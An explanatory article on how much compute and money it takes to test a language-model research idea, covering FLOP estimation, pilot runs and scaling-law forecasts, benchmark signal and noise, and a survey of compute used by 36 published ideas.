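# The compute cost of testing one AI research idea, from GPT-2 to today

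## What counts as testing an idea, and how is its compute measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text. During training, computers run trillions of words through a model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. An untested change could ruin the whole run, so developers try changes on smaller models first.

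A research idea here means any proposed change to how a model is made, such as a new architecture (the arrangement of layers that text passes through), a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), a different mix of web pages and code in the training data, or a new training method. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without the change and comparing them. The main resource this takes is compute, meaning the amount of computation.

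### From a small trial to the final run

A researcher testing a new optimiser, for example, starts with a model small enough to train on one chip in about an hour, mainly to find out whether training works at all. An idea that fails at this stage has used very little compute.

The next step is an ablation, which is two or more runs that differ in one ingredient. The researcher trains one model with the new optimiser and another with the old one, on the same data, and the gap between their errors measures the new optimiser's contribution. The comparison is only fair if both optimisers have good settings. Every optimiser has a learning rate, which sets how far it moves the parameters at each step, and the best value for the old optimiser may be a bad one for the new. The researcher therefore tries several values for each, and repeats some runs from different random starting points to see how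 much of the gap is due to chance.

If the gap persists, developers do larger pilot runs. A pilot run is any smaller training run that tests whether an idea works before a developer uses it in a larger one. Developers often arrange pilots of increasing size into a scaling ladder and extrapolate the results to the full-size model. The largest pilot may be a near-frontier experiment, which uses a set fraction, often 1%, of the current frontier model's compute.

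The company waits until then to use the optimiser in the final training run, which produces the released model. It usually makes many other changes at the same time, so the final run is a poor test of any single idea. To isolate the optimiser's effect at full size, the company would have to train a second model of the same size without it.

### Counting operations

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models a short rule gives the total for a training run:

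training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction from the text so far. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second calculation lets it carry the error back to the previous layer. Each of the two takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

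GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, is a good check on the rule. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³.

If training goes through the same text four times, those tokens count four times under this rule. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters each token uses count. The rule is an approximation, and it leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text.

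### From operations to dollars

A chip's data sheet lists its peak speed in FLOP per second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30–50% for large runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database. Individual measurements that Epoch AI collected range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

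With utilisation in hand, the conversion to money is simple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training. For example, a pilot run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6× rule. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes 84 GPU-hours and costs about $170 at $2 per GPU-hour.

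Both the utilisation and the price are uncertain. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and a utilisation of only 15–35% for pre-training (the main pass over text), because the Chinese companies they study use the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower connections. The pilot costs about $100 at 50% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, and about $670 at 15% and $3.00. The number format also affects the cost, since chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but Epoch AI counts operations the same way in every format. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ severalfold in price.

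Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs. Denain and Wu point to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. So a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

### One run, one idea, one budget

"The cost of testing an idea" can mean three amounts, and people often quote one as if it were another. The narrowest is the compute for a single run, like the $170 pilot above. Judging an idea takes more compute, because it requires every run in the comparison. The table below shows the cost of an invented programme for the new optimiser, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

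| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per run | Runs | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 30 | $50 |
| Medium pilots | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 | $1,000 |
| Large pilots | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2 | $33,700 |

The 30 small trials cover two optimisers, five learning rates and three random starting points. The medium stage drops to three learning rates and no repeats, and the last stage is a single pair. The whole programme costs about $35,000, roughly twice the price of its largest run, and the last two runs account for 97% of it. That follows from the 6× rule: a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, takes a hundred times the compute. The bill for judging an idea depends mostly on how large the last pilot has to be, and hardly at all on how many small trials come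 before it. (A laboratory that already has the run with the old optimiser on file can skip half of the final pair.)

The broadest figure is an average, which divides a company's whole experiment budget by the number of ideas it tries. If a company spends $1 billion on experiments and tries 1,000 ideas, the average is $1 million per idea, even if it dropped 900 of them after a $50 trial each. The budget also covers things that belong to no single idea. Denain and Wu list synthetic data (training text that models write) and models that companies train but never release. They estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments and final runs but not service to customers.

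Final-run compute can fall while experiment compute rises. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after the main pass over text, which took a lot of experimentation.

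### How much compute the final runs took

Each pilot's compute is compared with that of the final run, which outsiders have to estimate for most recent models. If the developer publishes the parameter and token counts, the 6× rule is enough. Otherwise, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and utilisation. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, it estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP from roughly 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip at an assumed 30% utilisation. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can infer compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

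Epoch AI's 90% confidence band extends a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, a confident estimate needs specific technical details from a reliable source, a likely one might use a detailed leak, and a speculative one might rest on a comparison with models of similar ability.

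GPT-3 is the only model in the table below whose developer directly disclosed its training compute. For GPT-2, OpenAI gave the parameter count, 1.5 billion, but not the number of tokens processed in training. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, estimates GPT-2's training compute at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* implies about 10²¹ FLOP. By the 6× rule, those figures correspond to about 560 billion and 110 billion tokens. The newest entry, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, as Our World in Data noted in December 2026.

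| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1–5 × 10²¹ | Outside estimates (Transformer, Bhatia) | Published figures differ fivefold |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | OpenAI's disclosure | Small |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports on chips and duration (Epoch AI) | Up to a factor of 31 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements (Epoch AI) | Rated "high-precision" |
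| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ to a few × 10²⁶ | Outside estimates (Epoch AI, Epoch AI) | Estimates differ several-fold |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models (Epoch AI) | Probably 0.5–2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) | A factor of 3 at best |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate (Our World in Data) | A factor of 3 at best |

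The band on GPT-4's compute is so wide that, taken literally, it runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. The low end is hard to believe because it is below Bhatia's estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5, the weaker model that came before GPT-4.

GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models gave it as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its later article on GPT-5 put the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's, which implies a few times 10²⁶ FLOP if OpenAI and xAI paid similar prices for compute.

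The table is probably also missing some of the models trained with the most compute. About half of the models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. Even so, the growth is far larger than the errors. From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, final-run compute rose somewhere between 190,000-fold and 940,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment at 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute would take 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the estimate for GPT-4's entire training run.

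### Total operations and hardware capacity

FLOP measure how much computation an experiment needs. How long it takes also depends on how many chips a developer can use at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At that rate, the 1% experiment would take about 16 hours, compared with nine months on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The chip time might cost about the same in both cases, but a researcher who has to wait nine months will in practice test something else.

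Some ideas take few operations to test but still need many chips, partly because the model has to fit in memory. A common way of training stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, including the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes before it processes any text. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing this much takes 200 of them.

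Communication between chips is another. Suppose an engineer has a new way to divide that trillion-parameter model among 10,000 chips, and wants to know how much time the chips will spend computing and how much they will spend waiting for one another. A hundred training steps of 4 million tokens each might be enough to find out. By the 6× rule, those steps take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of one large pilot in the optimiser programme. At 40% utilisation, they would finish in ten minutes and use about $3,400 of chip time. But a test on eight chips would not be enough, because the delays appear only when thousands of chips exchange data. The engineer needs the whole cluster for those ten minutes, and few organisations can spare one that large.

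## How does a small pilot run predict what a full training run will do?

Researchers can test most ideas, such as a new optimiser or data mix, on small models without using thousands of chips, because a language model's error falls predictably as training compute grows. They measure the error at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the final run.

### Fitting the curve

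Researchers usually measure the error as loss. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next in a text, and high if it gave them a low one. A scaling law relates the loss to training compute, often in this form:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the curve as closely as possible to the measured losses. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly.

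To test an idea, researchers choose a baseline, normally their best recipe, and train it at several sizes. They then train a second set of models at the same sizes with the idea added. They fit a curve to each set and extend both curves to the compute of the final run, where the gap between them is the predicted benefit. Before they trust the prediction, they compare the gap with the noise, which is the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe.

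A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so some developers convert it into compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a measure called compute efficiency, which is the compute the baseline would need to reach the new version's loss, divided by the compute the new version used. A value of 1.15 means the baseline would need 15% more compute to do as well. Reflection AI found that noise alone could produce changes of up to 5%. It accepted an idea if efficiency rose reliably across sizes without harming training stability or benchmark results.

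### A ladder in numbers

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new optimiser would help a planned final run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6× rule. The table shows an invented ladder for the test. Every model in it is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the final run.

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per run | Runs | Total, as share of final run | Loss, old optimiser | Loss, new optimiser |
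|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 14 | 0.04% | 2.500 | 2.489 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 10 | 0.10% | 2.396 | 2.387 |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4 | 0.16% | 2.306 | 2.298 |
| 4 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 2 | 0.32% | 2.228 | 2.221 |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | – | – | 1.977 | 1.973 |

At 0.5 billion parameters, the company tries five learning rates with each optimiser and repeats each optimiser's best run twice. At 1 billion, it tries three learning rates with each and again repeats the best run twice. It trains each optimiser twice at 2 billion and once at 4 billion. The 30 runs take 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.6% of the final run's compute. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, they cost about $52,000 and the final run costs $8.4 million.

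The curve for the old optimiser has b = −0.1 and c = 1.70. At 2 billion parameters, the new optimiser reaches a loss of 2.298 with 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. According to the curve, the old one would need 2.75 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute efficiency is 1.15. It is about the same at the other sizes. At full size, the forecast gap in loss is only 0.004, but if the efficiency holds, the new optimiser could match the old one's final loss with 13% less compute, saving about $1.1 million.

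Suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.002 in loss. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the gap of 0.007 at 4 billion parameters is suggestive but could be partly luck. At 0.5 billion, with three runs on each side, the gap of 0.011 is nearly seven standard deviations. This shows that the effect is real, but large runs are still needed to test whether it persists as models grow.

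The baseline runs can be reused, so testing the next idea takes only the other 15 runs. A near-frontier experiment would use two runs at 1% of the final run's compute, each training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Together they would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much as the whole ladder.

The models in Beam's ladder had about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for each token), while the final model has 23 billion. If the largest pilots had the final run's ratio of tokens to parameters, each would have taken about 7% of the final run's compute. Reflection AI tested every change on the ladder and, to save compute, occasionally trained the next-largest size with many proposed changes at once. If the result matched the projection, the combined changes became the new baseline. This spreads the compute for a large pilot over many ideas, and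 it can also reveal changes that work alone but interfere with one another.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of the form above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the prediction. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, the largest of those small runs took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-2.

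OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Performance on another task, Hindsight Neglect, rose again with GPT-4, although other researchers had proposed it as a task that larger models do worse on.

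Meta based its scaling laws for Llama 3 on training runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At today's prices and 40% utilisation, each run would cost between about $8 and $14,000. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs. At each compute budget, Meta trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that total compute stayed the same. It then took the size with the lowest loss at each budget and extrapolated from these sizes to the full budget. The loss curves also became flatter as the budget grew, so choosing a slightly wrong size raises the loss less in a large run.

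Meta forecast benchmark scores in two steps. It first used the small runs to predict how much probability the large model would assign to correct answers. It then used older, larger Llama 2 models to help fit an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly.

OpenAI and Meta used these forecasts to predict how good one recipe would be at full size, whereas a researcher with a new optimiser wants to know which of two recipes is better. A forecast accurate enough for the first purpose can be too coarse for the second. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%. The two optimisers in the ladder above differ by only 0.3–0.4%. A direct comparison can still work, because much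 of the forecasting error probably affects both versions alike.

### Carrying settings up to full size

These predictions assume that both the pilots and the final run use good hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Trying five learning rates at full size would take five times as much compute as a single full-size run. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, which is one reason it wanted methods that behave predictably across sizes.

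A good learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one. With a common optimiser such as Adam, each step moves every parameter by an amount roughly equal to the learning rate. Each unit in a layer adds up inputs from all the units in the layer before. If that earlier layer is twice as wide, the unit adds up twice as many small changes, mostly in the same direction, and its output moves twice as far. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2021) proposes halving the learning rate of such layers whenever the width doubles and adjusting the parameters' starting values, so that a step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Researchers can then use hyperparameter transfer, which means finding the best setting on a narrow model and using it on a wide one without another search.

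A company can also fit a scaling law to the best training settings. Reflection AI modelled the best peak learning rate as a product of powers of model size, token count and batch size (the amount of data processed per step). It took two of the exponents from earlier work and fitted the rest using extensive searches on its smaller models. With its exponent for token count, training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves the best learning rate.

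Both methods search for settings on small models, where each trial takes less compute. It also helps that a larger share of settings works well on large models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million.

### How often the small run picks the winner

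A company building a frontier model has no reason to also train the recipe that lost in the pilot at full size, so the best direct evidence on whether pilots pick the right recipe comes from much smaller models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on each of 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each combination was trained three times from different random starting points, for a total of 1,050 models, all trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The team, mostly from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, treated the 1-billion-parameter models as the full-size runs. They averaged those models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over the three repeats, then checked how often smaller models ranked a pair of datasets the same way.

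Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. By the 6× rule, each of these models took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, and cost $19 rather than $990 at 40% utilisation. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute improved it by a similar amount.

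An 80% success rate is useful for sorting a long list of ideas but risky for a final decision. A company that made ten such choices independently would get about two wrong. Many of those errors would probably be between nearly equal options, so choosing the worse one would make little difference.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and surprisingly, none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. In principle, a curve can show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which results at a single size cannot. Such crossings seemed to be frequent in the data, but they were hard to tell apart from noise. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a crossing in which 36 passes over Wikipedia-derived text gave a lower loss than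 24 at 35 million parameters, but a higher one at 80 million. Magnusson and colleagues' result may not hold for larger jumps in compute. DataDecide's target used about 50 times the compute of its 150-million-parameter runs, while OpenAI extrapolated ten-thousandfold. Rankings have more room to change over a larger jump, so trends should matter more.

### Choosing what to measure

What a pilot measures can matter as much as its size. In DataDecide, very small models predicted rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, models had to be close to full size to predict rankings better than chance.

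Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, looked for the reason across 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference in score between any two models of similar compute, divided by the average score. They defined noise as how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also relative to the average. For instance, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on the harder ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank datasets correctly, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone.

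Small models fail almost every problem on hard tasks, so ordinary scores barely distinguish them. Heineman and colleagues therefore tried bits per byte, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model can improve on this measure long before it solves anything. The table shows how often 150-million-parameter models ranked two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did.

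| Benchmark | Content | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 46.0% | 76.7% |
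| Average of all 30 | | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains in mathematics are less impressive than they look because the last column uses bits per byte to rank both the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH is therefore weak evidence of which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues used a similar measure on small models to predict how many problems the 1-billion-parameter models would solve. The predictions were about 80% correct for two programming benchmarks but close to chance for two mathematics benchmarks.

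Some ways of improving a pilot run's predictions require no extra training. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the accuracy of decisions based on 60-million-parameter models from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-benchmark average. They also found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratio, led to better decisions than the full set.

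Measuring loss on ordinary text avoids most of this trouble when an idea changes the model but not the data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. That relationship doesn't hold when the idea is a new dataset. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that when researchers compare datasets with small models, loss on ordinary text predicts later benchmark results poorly. Ideas about data are therefore harder to test with little compute than ideas about architecture.

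### Small models need careful tuning

Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, and others have reported that scaling laws based on models under 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the usual cause is poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on larger models, up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 16 the results were still too noisy, with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256.

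These models are so small that hundreds of runs use less compute than one run at 1 billion parameters. If data grows in step with parameters, one 1-billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million. So 256 runs use a quarter of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run if each model has 34 million parameters, and 0.4% if each has 4 million.

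Lourie and colleagues then applied the method to an old dispute over whether a model should rescale the numbers passing through it before each part of a layer (pre-norm) or after (post-norm). Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The team reached the same answer with about 1,500 runs at three model sizes, the largest with 134 million parameters. Together, these runs used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters.

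Their extrapolations were much less conclusive. When each design had its own value of c, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, the curves crossed beyond the tested sizes and post-norm ended up with the lower loss. When both designs shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. Small runs provide little information about c because their losses are still far above it, yet c determines which design is better at very large sizes. The team chose pre-norm because it did better within the measured range and was easier to tune, and they advise against simply picking the curve with the lowest end point.

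Small models seem to rank datasets more reliably when they are trained at a very low learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), a study with more than 20,000 runs, found that their rankings were unreliable at standard rates. A team that relied on those rankings and trained only its few top-ranked datasets at large scale could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary, far more than most new optimisers could recover. At learning rates below 0.0001, the small models' rankings had a correlation above 0.92 with those of the large models, for all three architectures tested. DataDecide's models, for comparison, used rates between 0.002 and 0.014.

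### What else changes in the full run

A final run is usually longer as well as larger. Companies train far past the point that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a run based on Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that used about 130 tokens per parameter, against about 10 in the ladder's longest comparable run. The ladder's forecasts were still within about 1% on average, although they were always too high. Stopping a pilot early can also mislead. In the same work, lower learning rates looked better for most of the run, but a higher one gave a better result after the final phase, when the learning rate falls towards zero.

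Long runs also repeat text. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were unique. A small pilot that drew from the whole collection would rarely repeat a page, so its results would favour a small set of excellent pages that the final run would have to repeat many times. Reflection AI shrank each data source in proportion to the length of the pilot, so pilots repeated it about as often as the final run would.

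Researchers can repeat a small run to see how much its score varies by chance, but they almost never repeat a full training run. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between repeated 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets on most tasks. If a final model scores a point above or below the forecast, its developer can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the difference was due to chance.

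A pilot can take much more chip time than an estimate based on its FLOP. By the 6× rule, DataDecide's models together took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or some 62,000 H100 hours at 40% utilisation. Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000 hours, 13 times as many. Small models that leave much of a chip idle, along with failed and discarded runs, probably explain much of the difference. At $2 an hour, the project cost about $1.6 million instead of $124,000. The invented ladder could cost more than $52,000 for the same reasons.

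Full-size runs lose efficiency too. Beam reached only 21% utilisation on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Hardware failures, which hardly affect a pilot, become routine at that scale. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of eight has a failure every seven or eight months, and a group of 6,144 has one every seven hours. Since the chips work in step, a single failure can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved checkpoint. Towards the end of Beam's training, the cluster spent 92.3% of its time on useful work.

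Mistakes are also much more expensive in a full run. If a pilot on one chip goes wrong, the researcher loses an afternoon and perhaps a few dollars. A lost day on Beam's cluster would cost about $295,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a flaw that appears only at the end could waste the whole run. A company therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence for a change to the final run than a researcher needs to try the next pilot.

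### Proving ideas out at successive scales

Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models at the time, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers come up with an idea, test it at different scales, and try to understand what went wrong. Most have long lists of ideas, so the hard part is deciding which ones deserve a larger run. Douglas thought the best researchers stood out for how fast they could run small-scale experiments.

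Douglas compared the process to the chart in the GPT-4 report, where small runs form a line of dots that leads to the final model. But "you never actually know if the trend will hold". Some changes that help small models hurt large ones, so researchers have to combine the trend with their own judgement. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that for every smooth curve in a published report there were many runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed. That is a reason to be careful with the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts, since companies have less incentive to publish forecasts that failed.

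Douglas said this uncertainty is also why companies keep training large models instead of spending the compute on more experiments. A team that works only at small scale may keep finding improvements that don't work at full size, and may not notice until it trains a large model. Each large run also tests the trends behind the previous round of pilots. But large runs and experiments compete for the same chips, and Douglas said that most laboratories were somewhat short of compute for experiments. He guessed that with ten times as much, the Gemini programme would move about five times as fast.

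## How much compute have published ideas taken to test?

Companies rarely reveal how much compute their pilot runs use. But researchers who publish a new idea usually describe the models they trained to test it, so an outsider can add up the compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 ideas. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow progress in AI methods by limiting access to compute.

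### Adding up 36 ideas

Barnett started from two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had described the training in detail. The list covers pre-training ideas that went into these models or their direct predecessors. It leaves out ideas that neither developer used, even if many papers cite them.

For each idea, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the estimates. For the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, the total includes the ablations as well as the main models. Some researchers sent Barnett figures directly. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used. The Transformer was trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100.

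The table shows some of the results. The costs are what the same operations would cost today on H100s, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, not what the researchers paid.

| Idea | Year | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Cost today | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Process text using attention | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $56 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Share out the optimiser's data among chips | Negligible | Negligible | 51 |
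| PTD-P | 2021 | Combine several ways of dividing a model among chips | Negligible | Negligible | 485 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | $147,000 | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Compute attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $870 | 2.6 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Store less data for attention | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $2,700 | 2.2 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Train a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | $540,000 | Unknown |

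Barnett could measure the compute for 27 of the ideas. It ranged from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of nearly 200,000. The median was 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $3,900, less than a tenth of the hypothetical $52,000 ladder. All the models in the Transformer paper together took a third as much compute as the $170, 1-billion-parameter pilot.

The other nine ideas, a quarter of the list, needed negligible compute. Eight of them are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, mostly by dividing the work among chips. ZeRO, for example, doesn't change what a model learns, so a few training steps are enough to test it. Such tests still need a lot of hardware, as the engineer's ten-minute test on 10,000 chips did. ZeRO needs the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and PTD-P nearly 500. The ninth idea is SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens.

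Some ideas that leave the mathematics unchanged still have large totals. FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention, but its inventors also trained models with it. Tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several chips, has a total of 7.0 × 10²² FLOP because its inventors also trained models with billions of parameters. Barnett's figures therefore measure the compute researchers used, which can be far more than they needed to test the idea.

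### How fast the totals have grown

Excluding ideas that took negligible compute, Barnett found that the FLOP per idea grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38). That is about 100-fold over five years, with a range of 22-fold to 440-fold. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical idea roughly doubled every year.

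The ten ideas published by the end of 2021 with measurable compute took a median of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to test. The eight from 2024 took a median of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much.

Some of this growth may come from a change in who did the testing. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 ideas that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and 4 of those 5 took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP to test. Barnett notes that developers are more likely to cite their own work. A company that already has a large cluster can run a bigger test than a university group, even if a smaller one would have been convincing.

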